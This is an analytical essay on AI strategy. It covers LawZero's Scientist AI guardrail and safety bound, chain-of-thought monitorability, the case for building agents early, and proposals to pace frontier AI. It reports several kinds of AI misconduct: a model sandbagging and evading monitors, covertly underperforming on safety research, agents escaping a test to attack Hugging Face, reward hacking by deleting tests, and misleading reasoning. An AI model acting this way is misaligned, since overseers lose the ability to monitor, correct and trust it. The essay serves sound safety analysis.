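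The Predictor is trained to explain why a source wrote X, and one possible explanation is always that X is true. It therefore learns to estimate whether claims are true, whereas a language model learns to continue the text as its author might. If a character in a novel begs not to die, the Predictor has to account for that sentence, but its training does not encourage it to adopt the sentiment. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that bear on a question, like steps in an argument. The Predictor gives each statement a probability and can average over them, and people can inspect the chain.

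The Predictor starts with a prior, P₀, over all the statements it can express, and a fixed dataset, D. Its target for any statement y in context x is the posterior probability P₀(y | x, D), which is what a perfect Bayesian reasoner would believe after seeing the data. Each posterior has only one correct value, and more computing power should bring the Predictor closer to it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio's team contrasts this with current systems, which they think become more prone to deception as companies train them with more compute. If they are right, extra compute for Scientist AI would raise V_T and also make the system arrive sooner.

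Training a system to predict accurately could still give it a reason to interfere with the world. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to be right. To avoid this, a requirement called consequence-invariance bars the Predictor's training from depending on what happens after its answers are released. The Predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but its developers may not reward it for those effects or use them to choose between versions of it.

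Bengio and colleagues illustrate a formal version of this requirement with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the released prediction. A Predictor that meets the requirement must treat the two directions as mirror images, so it cannot push the number toward 7 from both sides, but it can still push it toward zero, which is its own mirror image. The requirement's protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper does not analyze. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to test from a system's behavior whether its training met the requirement.

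### The guardrail and the safety bound

A disinterested Predictor would tell a poisoner the truth about a recipe. Ordinary software around the Predictor therefore asks it a further question before releasing an answer: how much more likely does a specified harm, H, become if the answer goes out? The software withholds the answer if

> logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate, α is a threshold that people choose, and logit(p) is the log of the odds p/(1 − p). In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 30% chance that answering will cause harm. If the chance without an answer were 1% (an invented figure), answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, and the software would return "noprediction".

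This protects nobody if the Predictor underestimates harm in a way that happens to serve some hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of H by more than a set limit. They prove that

> probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If we group randomly initialized Predictors by approximate training error, R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the most by which training can multiply a group's dangerous fraction.

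The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many mistakes that fit together. Suppose a chatbot could seriously damage 100 users' mental health only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper calls this number merely illustrative, and its proof does not assume independence. Mistakes can share a cause, so if one blind spot about mental health caused all 10,000, the fraction could be as high as 1%.

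They argue that C should be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points toward dangerous Predictors. But the proof assumes a bound on C, and nobody can currently calculate C or R. If R were one in a million, a C of 1,000 would give a bound of 0.1%, and a C of 100,000 would give 10%. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small.

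The bound also covers only part of what V_T has to include. It leaves out misuse, errors caused by too little data or compute, and any agent that someone builds on top of the Predictor.

### What LawZero has built

LawZero began in Montreal in June 2025. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* puts its starting funds at $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts them at $40 million. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to it. LawZero plans to spend the money on researchers, a Berlin office and its own computing infrastructure in Canada (LawZero, 2026).

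The technical evidence is much weaker than the funding. The 2026 safety case lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. It also leaves empirical validation to future work, including tests of whether the distinction between facts and claims carries over to subjects where the data contain few direct facts. This gap is large because most human knowledge outside mathematics and the formal sciences reaches the system as claims. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

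Bengio is nonetheless optimistic. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that he had felt desperate about catastrophic risks three years earlier, but had since become very convinced that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. He may well be right, but a funder deciding what to accelerate also needs to know when such systems will work and how well, and no published measurements exist for estimating either.

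### First, or alongside agents?

Supporters of deep learning want it to reach general capability first. It is less clear that LawZero wants this for Scientist AI.

In 2025, Bengio's team proposed three uses for non-agentic AI: a tool for scientists, a guardrail that checks the actions of other companies' agents, and a research tool for building superintelligent AI more safely. They also wrote that people must not build superintelligent agents without first finding a way to make them safe by design. This requirement about order applies only to superintelligence, and the team did not say that non-agentic AI has to reach general capability before agents do. They plan to prepare short-term and long-term solutions in parallel because they don't know how much time is left.

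LawZero's immediate plans are mostly about the guardrail. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the near-term goal as a tool to attach to existing models, and quotes a LawZero employee named Saine as saying that "maybe at the end" there will be a new model to rival ChatGPT or Claude. LawZero also promotes Scientist AI as a way to monitor the most advanced systems and block harmful actions. This evidence suggests that LawZero is preparing for agents to come first, while keeping open the possibility of replacing them.

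A guardrail raises V_A, the chance of a good outcome if agents come first, without changing which architecture is likely to come first. With the inputs of the worked example, raising V_A from 75% to 80% would add 3 points, compared with 0.94 from bringing tools forward by a year without spillover. A guardrail could help even if Scientist AI had no chance of coming first.

Companies might release agents sooner if they had a guardrail to rely on. If that brought generally capable agents forward by a year, the net gain would fall from 3 points to about 0.9. In that case, a guardrail that raised V_A by less than about 3.7 points would do more harm than good.

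The guardrail also has to keep up with the agents it monitors. Bengio told reporters at LawZero's launch that it must be at least as smart as they are, and that he hoped to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. So the guardrail can arrive after the agents, but not much later. It also has to withstand agents that try to fool it, and the safety bound does not cover adversarial inputs. Bengio and colleagues expect some resistance to such inputs, because the system would treat a planted instruction as a record that somebody wrote those words.

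### When the argument works

This argument is harder to make for deep learning because it is already ahead. The table below uses assumptions that deliberately favor the argument: a 90% chance of a good outcome if deep learning comes first, zero if evolved AI does, and no spillover. The standard deviation of the gap between their arrival dates is again 5 years, and the lever brings deep learning forward by one year.

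| Expected lead of deep learning (years) | Chance that it comes first | Rise in that chance (points) | Break-even value of a year's preparation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 99.9% | 0.07 | 0.06 |

With a ten-year lead, the speed-up does harm if another year of preparation for deep learning is worth more than 0.8 points. The worked example put that value at 0.5 points for tools and 2 points for agents, so the argument would succeed if deep learning stayed tool-like and fail if it became agentic. The supporters' concession about agents therefore weakens their argument more than they acknowledge. Deep learning could lack two of the five properties and still be safer than the AI evolution would produce, but the more dangerous it is in itself, the more harm is done by hurrying it.

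The argument is more likely to succeed if it rests on what people do with the lead. Suppose the date of evolved AI is fixed. Bringing deep learning forward by a year then gives people one year less to prepare for deep learning, but one year more to use it in preparing for evolved AI. If the year gained is worth more than the year lost, g_T is negative, and the speed-up is worthwhile even when it doesn't change which kind arrives first. This requires that people spend the extra year on safety, and that nobody uses the deep learning models to get simulated evolution working sooner.

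Scientist AI has the opposite problem, because it is behind agents. The further behind it is, the less spillover is acceptable from speeding it up. V_T also has to be high, which requires people to keep the Predictor out of agentic loops or use it to make the later arrival of agents much safer. A funder who doubts that people will do either can still support the guardrail, if it would be ready in time and would not bring agents forward by much.

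## The case for building agents sooner

People who want agents built sooner doubt that anyone can hold them back for long, and they give two separate arguments for building them early. The first is that agents are the dangerous kind of AI, so they should be built while they would still be weak. The second is that agents that are built from language models and work in readable steps are among the safer ways to reach powerful AI, and that neglecting them now would lead to a sudden jump in ability later.

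### The planning overhang

People who worried about AI used to expect AI systems to be agents from the start. They thought the first agents would pursue goals but plan badly and understand little of the world, so they would have about as much influence as an ordinary person. Better agents would follow gradually.

Language models became good at planning and forecasting before they pursued any goals. A competent agent built later can use these abilities from the start, so it may never go through a weak stage. This is the reason for the proposal to speed up work on agents and slow down work on models that plan.

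The argument also counts against some safety research. If researchers come to understand a language model's internals well enough to stop it from inventing facts, the model becomes a better planner for people, but also for any later agent that uses it. On this view, the research is clearly worthwhile only if it also works on the agent, for instance by helping people understand the agent.

This argument assumes that better planning tools help a future agent more than they help people, at least up to human level. As an example with invented numbers, suppose people plan at level 100 and a language model improves from 90 to 110. People can use the better of their own plan and the model's, so they go from 100 to 110. An agent with no planning skill of its own relies on the model's plans, so it goes from 90 to 110 and gains twice as much. If the model instead improves from 50 to 100, people gain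 nothing and the agent gains 50.

Above 100, both gain equally. The case for slowing planning tools is therefore strongest while the tools are worse than people, and language models were already better than many people at forecasting by 2024. The case for building agents sooner doesn't weaken similarly, because planners will have improved by the time a late agent arrives. The example also exaggerates the asymmetry a little, since a mediocre plan that costs a few cents can still help someone who is busy or plans badly.

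I think the bigger problem is that the argument treats the planner and the agent as separate systems.

An overhang requires a planner that agents aren't yet using, but most current agents are language models running in a loop. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), for example, trains language models to plan trips by making dozens of calls to outside tools. These models are already agents, so any planning skill they gain is in use immediately. Unused planning skill therefore probably won't build up much, though unused hardware still could.

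In the worked example, hurrying agents was justified only if each year of delay made an agents-first outcome at least 1.7 points worse. That is also harder to believe if agents absorb new planning skill as it appears.

Early agents do have the advantage that people can learn from their failures. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) cites the policy researcher Peter Wildeford as saying that reading the models' written reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. So the lessons from early agents depend a good deal on whether people can read their reasoning, as does the second argument.

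### Agents made of readable steps

The second argument dates from 2023, when agents such as Auto-GPT barely worked. It concerns agents in which a language model does small tasks that a person could understand and scaffolding passes the results along in ordinary language. Supporters claimed that such an agent is safer than a larger model doing the same work by itself.

One reason to build the agent sooner is that it advances by steps that people would rate highly. At each step the model estimates what a sensible person would do next, so it tends to drop plans that people would find unacceptable. Nobody has to turn the goal into a numerical score, which matters because a system trained on a score may learn to raise it without doing the job (reward hacking).

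Good scaffolding also gets more out of a weaker model, so AI that helps with safety research could arrive while individual models were still fairly simple. Supporters thought this made deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal, less likely. They linked that risk to the complexity of whatever training optimizes as a single piece. Because the parts of a scaffolded system communicate in plain language, people can also check what it is doing and step in at many points.

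Neglecting such agents would create its own overhang. Companies in 2023 were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents mattered a lot for performance, a small investment later could produce a large, sudden improvement. Investing in agents early would use up the easy improvements while the models were still weak, so later progress would be slower.

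### Half a day back for every day

Supporters put rough numbers on this. They guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, and they considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. They also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about two days now. Speeding up by a day therefore costs one present day and returns half a day that counts double:

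> −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0

Supporters argue that a later day is worth more because many more people will be working on safety by then and can study failures in systems close to the dangerous ones. They also argue that governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. For policy, they thought a day in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and they expected the value of a day to double several more times.

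The table gives the net effect of a one-day speed-up, in present days, under other assumptions.

| Days given back | If a later day is worth 1 present day | If it is worth 2 | If it is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −1.25 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If later days are worth twice as much, the speed-up is harmful at a give-back of 0.4 and beneficial at 0.6. Both values are well inside the range supporters considered reasonable, so the calculation can't determine whether the speed-up does more good than harm.

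The top row covers speed-ups that slow progress later. Some speed-ups must do this, because speeding up every kind of AI progress by a day makes powerful AI arrive exactly one day sooner, so the time lost later averages zero across all kinds of progress. Supporters expected the loss to be above average in neglected fields, where later investors would have found the easy improvements anyway, and below average in heavily funded ones. They put the loss above zero for software and well below zero for computing hardware.

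So the estimate for agents should have fallen as companies invested in them. Agents are no longer neglected. OpenAI, for example, uses the model described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) as a coding agent and sells it as the basis of always-on agents. If the give-back is now 0.2, a later day would have to be worth five present days for the speed-up to break even.

The doubling also has to come from the stage AI has reached, not from the passage of time. If later days are more valuable because researchers have capable systems to study, that benefit remains when the systems arrive early. But some of the benefit is lost if it depends on universities having trained more researchers and parliaments having passed more laws. If that loss reduced the value of a later day from 2 present days to 1.8, the net effect would fall from zero to −0.1.

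Bringing agents forward by a year lost 2.47 points in the worked example, which valued every year of preparation equally. If half of that year is regained and counts double, it makes up for the lost preparation, and the loss shrinks to about 0.57 points. Some loss remains because agents still arrive half a year sooner, which makes tools 3.8 points less likely to come first. Anyone who thinks readable agents are as safe as tools would not count this remaining loss.

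Supporters guessed that improving agents was slightly good for safety on balance, but they would have hesitated to speed agents up on purpose. They strongly discouraged other people from making it their project, because AI companies were already looking for the same improvements and successful agents would attract money to AI in general. They used the calculation mainly to defend publishing information about what agents can do.

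### Where the agency comes from

Critics answered in 2023 that developers would not stick to readable steps but would turn to end-to-end reinforcement learning, which trains a whole system on the final result of a task without prescribing the steps in between. They thought this was the fastest way to get capable agents, but one of the worst for auditing or aligning them. They said training on people's ratings was already pushing in that direction, because it favors short answers and so encourages models to plan without writing the plan down.

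Supporters replied that language models do much better when they reason in writing, and that the models learned to do this by copying people. They expected the gaps between answering immediately, reasoning in writing and using tools to keep growing, and end-to-end training to add little. They predicted that even models trained end to end would have reasoning steps that at least look understandable. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, gave them some support, because removing parts of its scaffolding made it play worse. Supporters also narrowed their claim to the benefits of understanding and improving scaffolding, and said this work would do little to help anyone optimize an agent end to end.

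Distinguishing the possible sources of an agent's agency helps clarify the dispute. A language model might imitate a goal-pursuing character in its training text, though this seems unlikely to produce a very competent agent. Scaffolding can supply agency explicitly, with a goal written in plain language and plans that the system writes out as it goes. People can read the plans and rewrite the goal. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, can also produce agency if it selects for success at long tasks. The resulting goals are encoded somewhere in the model's numerical weights rather than written by a person.

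Many agents combine scaffolding with fine-tuning, which makes their written plans less trustworthy. Training that gives a system its own goals may also give it a reason to misrepresent its plans. A cautious developer could fine-tune a model to answer small questions truthfully and helpfully, but avoid fine-tuning it to bring about large results. Extensive automated search for the scaffold that performs best on one fixed task carries a similar risk, because the winning scaffold may pursue the task in ways that its messages don't show.

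But reinforcement learning doesn't have to reward results. Supporters favored rewarding each proposed action according to an overseer's judgment of it. If an agent is repairing a program, for example, a reward for passing the tests can reinforce deleting them, whereas an overseer who sees that proposal can reject it before it has any effect. Supporters thought this approach would be about as safe as imitating people and more competitive. It would still be less competitive than training on results if overseers couldn't recognize good actions they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

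### How developers train agents now

The critics were mostly right about training. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason, according to its system card. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes a broader shift from handwritten prompts toward agents that learn their behavior through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

*T1* (2026) comes close to what the critics predicted. It presents a 122-billion-parameter agent that works through a computer's command line and can take more than 300 turns on one task. The agent is trained purely by reinforcement learning on the outcome of each task, which a program checks. Its agency comes from fine-tuning. A person can still read the commands it issues, but nothing in its training rewards it for making their purpose clear.

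*From Outcomes to Actions* notes that training methods for multi-step tasks often become unstable or scale poorly in complex environments. These problems may leave some room for scaffolding, but the direction of the field is clear enough.

### How readable the reasoning still is

At first, models still reasoned in writing after the change in training. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of thinking in a single step of computation, so for a hard problem it writes an intermediate result on a scratchpad and reads it back in. A person or another model can monitor this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehavior.

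Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, considered monitoring a model's chain of thought promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found, encouragingly, that leading models were poor at shaping their written reasoning on request. A model that can't do this probably can't disguise its reasoning from a monitor either.

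Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks.

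The system card reports how well models can control their reasoning. Testers asked models to solve a problem while following a rule about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra could even write long passages that appeared to be about a different question.

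Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it, and is still looking for the cause. This supports the critics' worry about end-to-end training, but doesn't show that every form of reinforcement learning has the same effect.

Most of the loss in monitorability occurs simply because Astra writes less. Its chains of thought are shorter and more often nearly empty, and most of the difference disappears when they are as long as Sol's. A few problems remain even in longer chains. In one test on health questions, information that the testers had added shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning read as though Astra had reached them independently.

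Astra's results count against the view, held by some people in the 2023 debate, that models of the current type would need written reasoning for anything complicated because they were bad at chaining several steps silently. The system card cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task models can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

There are reasons not to read too much into these findings. OpenAI points out that they come largely from tests in which people told Astra to evade monitoring. In other OpenAI tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks it was flagged for serious misbehavior about half as often. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so it may be able to evade monitoring mainly on tasks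 that need little reasoning. Still, when a safer model is harder to monitor, people have to rely more on tests like these to judge that it is safer.

### Why readability is under pressure

Part of the concern about Astra is its recurrent-depth architecture, which passes information through some of the model's layers more than once before the model writes anything. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that this seems to make models more capable and their reasoning sparser. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the longest sequence of computations in Astra is within a factor of two of that in GPT-4. Several critics Kahn consulted were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies may adopt the technique and take it further.

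Architecture is only one of the things that can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, but so does a better base model (the model before fine-tuning). Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) also finds a strong link between how well a base model predicts text and how much its fine-tuned versions can do without writing out their reasoning. If that is right, readability would decline somewhat even if developers gave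 up end-to-end training.

Readable text can also mislead. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation in which one OpenAI model checked records of violations by another. The checker missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not said how many records the comparison included or why the checker did worse, so the result may not generalize. Exame also reports that in other experiments, reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

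*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI report that describes a more practical failure. On matched coding tasks, Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as improving AI's capabilities. In most of the real sessions that first raised suspicion, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence of strategy behind it, and that the model might find such tasks dubious without openly refusing. But an agent like this is not much help to people who wanted agents early for safety research.

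It may be possible to make a model's reasoning readable again. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. This training uses no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to fool one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, and monitorability improved in all three. It is still unclear whether the method works on a model like Astra.

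Developers could also use smaller models that write out more of their reasoning. Inc. Russia reports that earlier OpenAI research found that a relatively small model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor, much as supporters of readable agents argued in 2023, but it needs more computing power to run. Recurrent-depth models, by contrast, matched ordinary models with 50% to 90% less computing power in studies Kahn cites, so a developer who avoided recurrent depth might pay two to ten times as much for the same performance. General funding for agents will therefore tend to go to less readable ones, and a funder who accepts the 2023 argument would have to pay specifically for readability.

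## The case for slowing agents, or slowing everything

People who doubt that agents will stay readable, or that a safer kind of AI can overtake them, may prefer to slow AI down. Some would hold back agents, or any AI that nobody knows how to control, and keep developing tools. Others would slow the most advanced AI of every kind, because they think safety research lags behind whichever kind arrives first.

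### Holding back AGI and keeping tools

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants to go "full steam ahead" with tools and hold back artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He makes the case in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a reply to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei had described a strategy for democracies to scale up AI quickly and get ahead of their adversaries. Tegmark calls this a suicide race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but both sides lose if either builds an AGI it can't control.

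Tegmark would allow every AI tool that meets national safety standards, with strict rules for dangerous tools and few or none for harmless ones. A company that wanted to build AGI would first have to give a quantitative guarantee that it was safe. Tegmark bases this on the standards for jet engines, whose risk of failure must be below 0.0001% per hour, and nuclear reactors, whose risk of meltdown must be below 0.0001% per year. The requirement would cover development as well as release, as rules do for research that could start a pandemic.

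Tegmark expects the United States and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft. They could then press other countries to follow, so that companies couldn't escape to places with weak rules. If we have to wait another couple of decades for AGI, he thinks it will be worth it.

Nobody can currently give the guarantee Tegmark asks for. Even the safety bound for Scientist AI depends on two quantities that nobody can calculate. The standard would therefore work as a ban of unknown length, although he hopes that the profits from a controllable AGI would give companies a strong reason to end it.

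In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to close the "gates" to AI that is at once smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose, much as they have limited nuclear technology and the bioengineering of humans. Hard global limits would hold general capability at roughly the human level, but companies could still build many other forms of AI. Aguirre thinks this would take less international cooperation than one might expect, and that people could later decide to go further if they had strong safety guarantees.

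The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked for something similar in 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe.

Aguirre's proposal depends partly on architecture, because autonomy is one of the properties he would restrict. Tegmark's depends on whether people can control the system. He counts self-driving cars as tools, although they choose and carry out their own actions, and he would ban a system that only answers questions if it were generally capable and nobody could guarantee its safety. Critics complained that "tool AI" in this sense is just a new name for controllable AI. They have a point, and it affects the forecast, because Tegmark's rule would make controllable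 AI come first, and controllable AI may or may not be tool-like.

### Slowing the whole frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives also signed it. The signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

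The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet or say how long a slowdown should last, so people who disagreed about both could sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a collection of reactions compiled by thezvi, Dean Ball of OpenAI says he doesn't know whether or when a slowdown will be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) thought the statement too mild. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge's chance of disaster was 2–20% or above 90%, the authorities would close it at once. In September, state lawmakers who had led the passage of three AI safety laws also went further than the statement. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to start working together on pacing, which they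 thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for an actual slowdown. He writes that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also worried him, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

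His plan has three parts:

- Each company gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

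Companies would keep training models throughout. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment.

Amodei also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Supporters of early agents gave a similar reason for valuing a later day more than a present one. The main difference is that Amodei thinks the more valuable days have arrived.

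Amodei proposed legislation in November, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he recommends mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that this approach works only if careful engineering and moderate caution are enough to make the risk acceptable.

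Neither the employees' argument nor Amodei's depends on whether tools or agents come first. A limit on automated research would mostly affect agents, since running experiments takes long sequences of actions, but the reason for the limit is speed. Amodei's argument does assume that the dangerous systems will resemble the models researchers can study now. If brain-like AI came first, two years of experiments on language models might teach people much less about it.

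### Delay compared with acceleration

In the worked example, delaying agents by a year did more good than bringing tools forward by a year. Both had the same effect on which arrived first, but the delay added preparation time while the speedup reduced it. The difference grows when spillover is included.

Delaying one kind of AI can also delay the other, just as speeding one up can speed up the other. The table shows net changes in the chance of a good outcome, in percentage points.

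| Spillover | Tools a year earlier | Agents a year later |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.94 | +2.22 |
| One half | −0.19 | +1.82 |
| Full | −1.40 | +1.40 |

Spillover turns speeding up tools from a benefit into a harm, but it only makes delaying agents less useful, because a delay that also affects tools still gives people more time to prepare. With full spillover, delaying agents delays everything, and the whole benefit comes from the extra time to prepare. A funder who is unsure how closely tools and agents are linked therefore has a good reason to prefer delay, provided that somebody can enforce it.

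Longer delays to agents make it more likely that tools come first. If agents arrived five years later and tools arrived on time, the chance would rise to 77%. With Tegmark's delay of a couple of decades, it would be practically certain.

The example also assumes that a year of preparation before agents is worth 2 points, which is probably much less than Amodei has in mind. If two extra years would halve the 25% danger from an agents-first outcome, delaying everything for those two years would be worth about 7.9 points. Speeding up tools would look worse on the same assumption, because the spillover at which it breaks even would fall from 0.42 to 0.21.

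These figures measure only the chance of avoiding catastrophe, so they leave out what people lose by waiting. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan warn against taking a slowdown lightly when AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labor. They recommend preparing for a slowdown now, with measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be overblown.

Some opponents of slowing reject the formula's scale because they wouldn't count the replacement of humanity by AI as a catastrophe. Tegmark quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked, "Why shouldn’t those who are the smartest become powerful?" Someone who agrees with Sutton would give humanity's replacement a much higher value than the formula's zero, and would then have little reason to wait for better methods of control.

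### Restricting agents when tools can become agents

A ban on agents is hard to enforce if anyone can turn a capable tool into an agent with a short loop of code. Critics told Tegmark that even a benign assistant, if powerful enough, could produce catastrophic code in response to a single question. He replied that reasonable standards would presumably ban such unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones.

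That seems the right answer, but the most capable tools would then have to wait as well, so the policy would no longer be quite full acceleration. It would move down the table toward full spillover, and the benefit would fall from 2.22 points to somewhere nearer 1.40, most of which comes from preparation time.

Regulators could instead leave the tools alone and look for the loops that turn them into agents. These loops run on the same chips as ordinary question answering, so inspectors would need access to the software to find them. If inspectors missed most of the loops, agents would arrive about when they would have anyway, and people willing to break the law would run the first ones.

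Aguirre's limits are less vulnerable to this problem, because they also cap the tools' capabilities. A tool that somebody converted illegally would be about as capable as a person. Many fast copies of it could still be dangerous, but less so than copies of something much smarter.

### Developers who don't slow down

Companies that slow down may fall behind those that don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares them to prisoners who would all do better by cooperating but each have a reason to defect. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that every week a company waits, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI allowed for this pressure in 2025, when it said in its safety framework it might relax its requirements if a competitor released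 a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

In June 2026 the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, "Zero chance there will be a slowdown" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Even leaving China aside, he said, "Elon Musk would never slow down". In September Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could only hold back what they released. Holding back releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped from a test inside OpenAI.

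An agreement between the companies would remove the disadvantage of slowing down first, but Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei wants the government to grant a waiver. The voluntary pacing that the state lawmakers asked for may therefore need the federal government's permission.

Slowing agents is harder to justify if Chinese developers don't slow down too. Suppose, with the inputs of the worked example, that American developers delayed their agents by a year while Chinese developers, six months behind, kept their pace. Generally capable agents would then arrive only six months late, and Chinese developers would build them. That delay alone is worth 1.15 points. If the Chinese agents were more than about 2 points less likely to turn out well, the American delay would do more harm than good.

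If restrictions slowed American AI companies, Chinese developers might catch up more slowly than their current pace suggests, because they learn from American models and copy methods that American companies have already proved. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies closely. The United States would therefore lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

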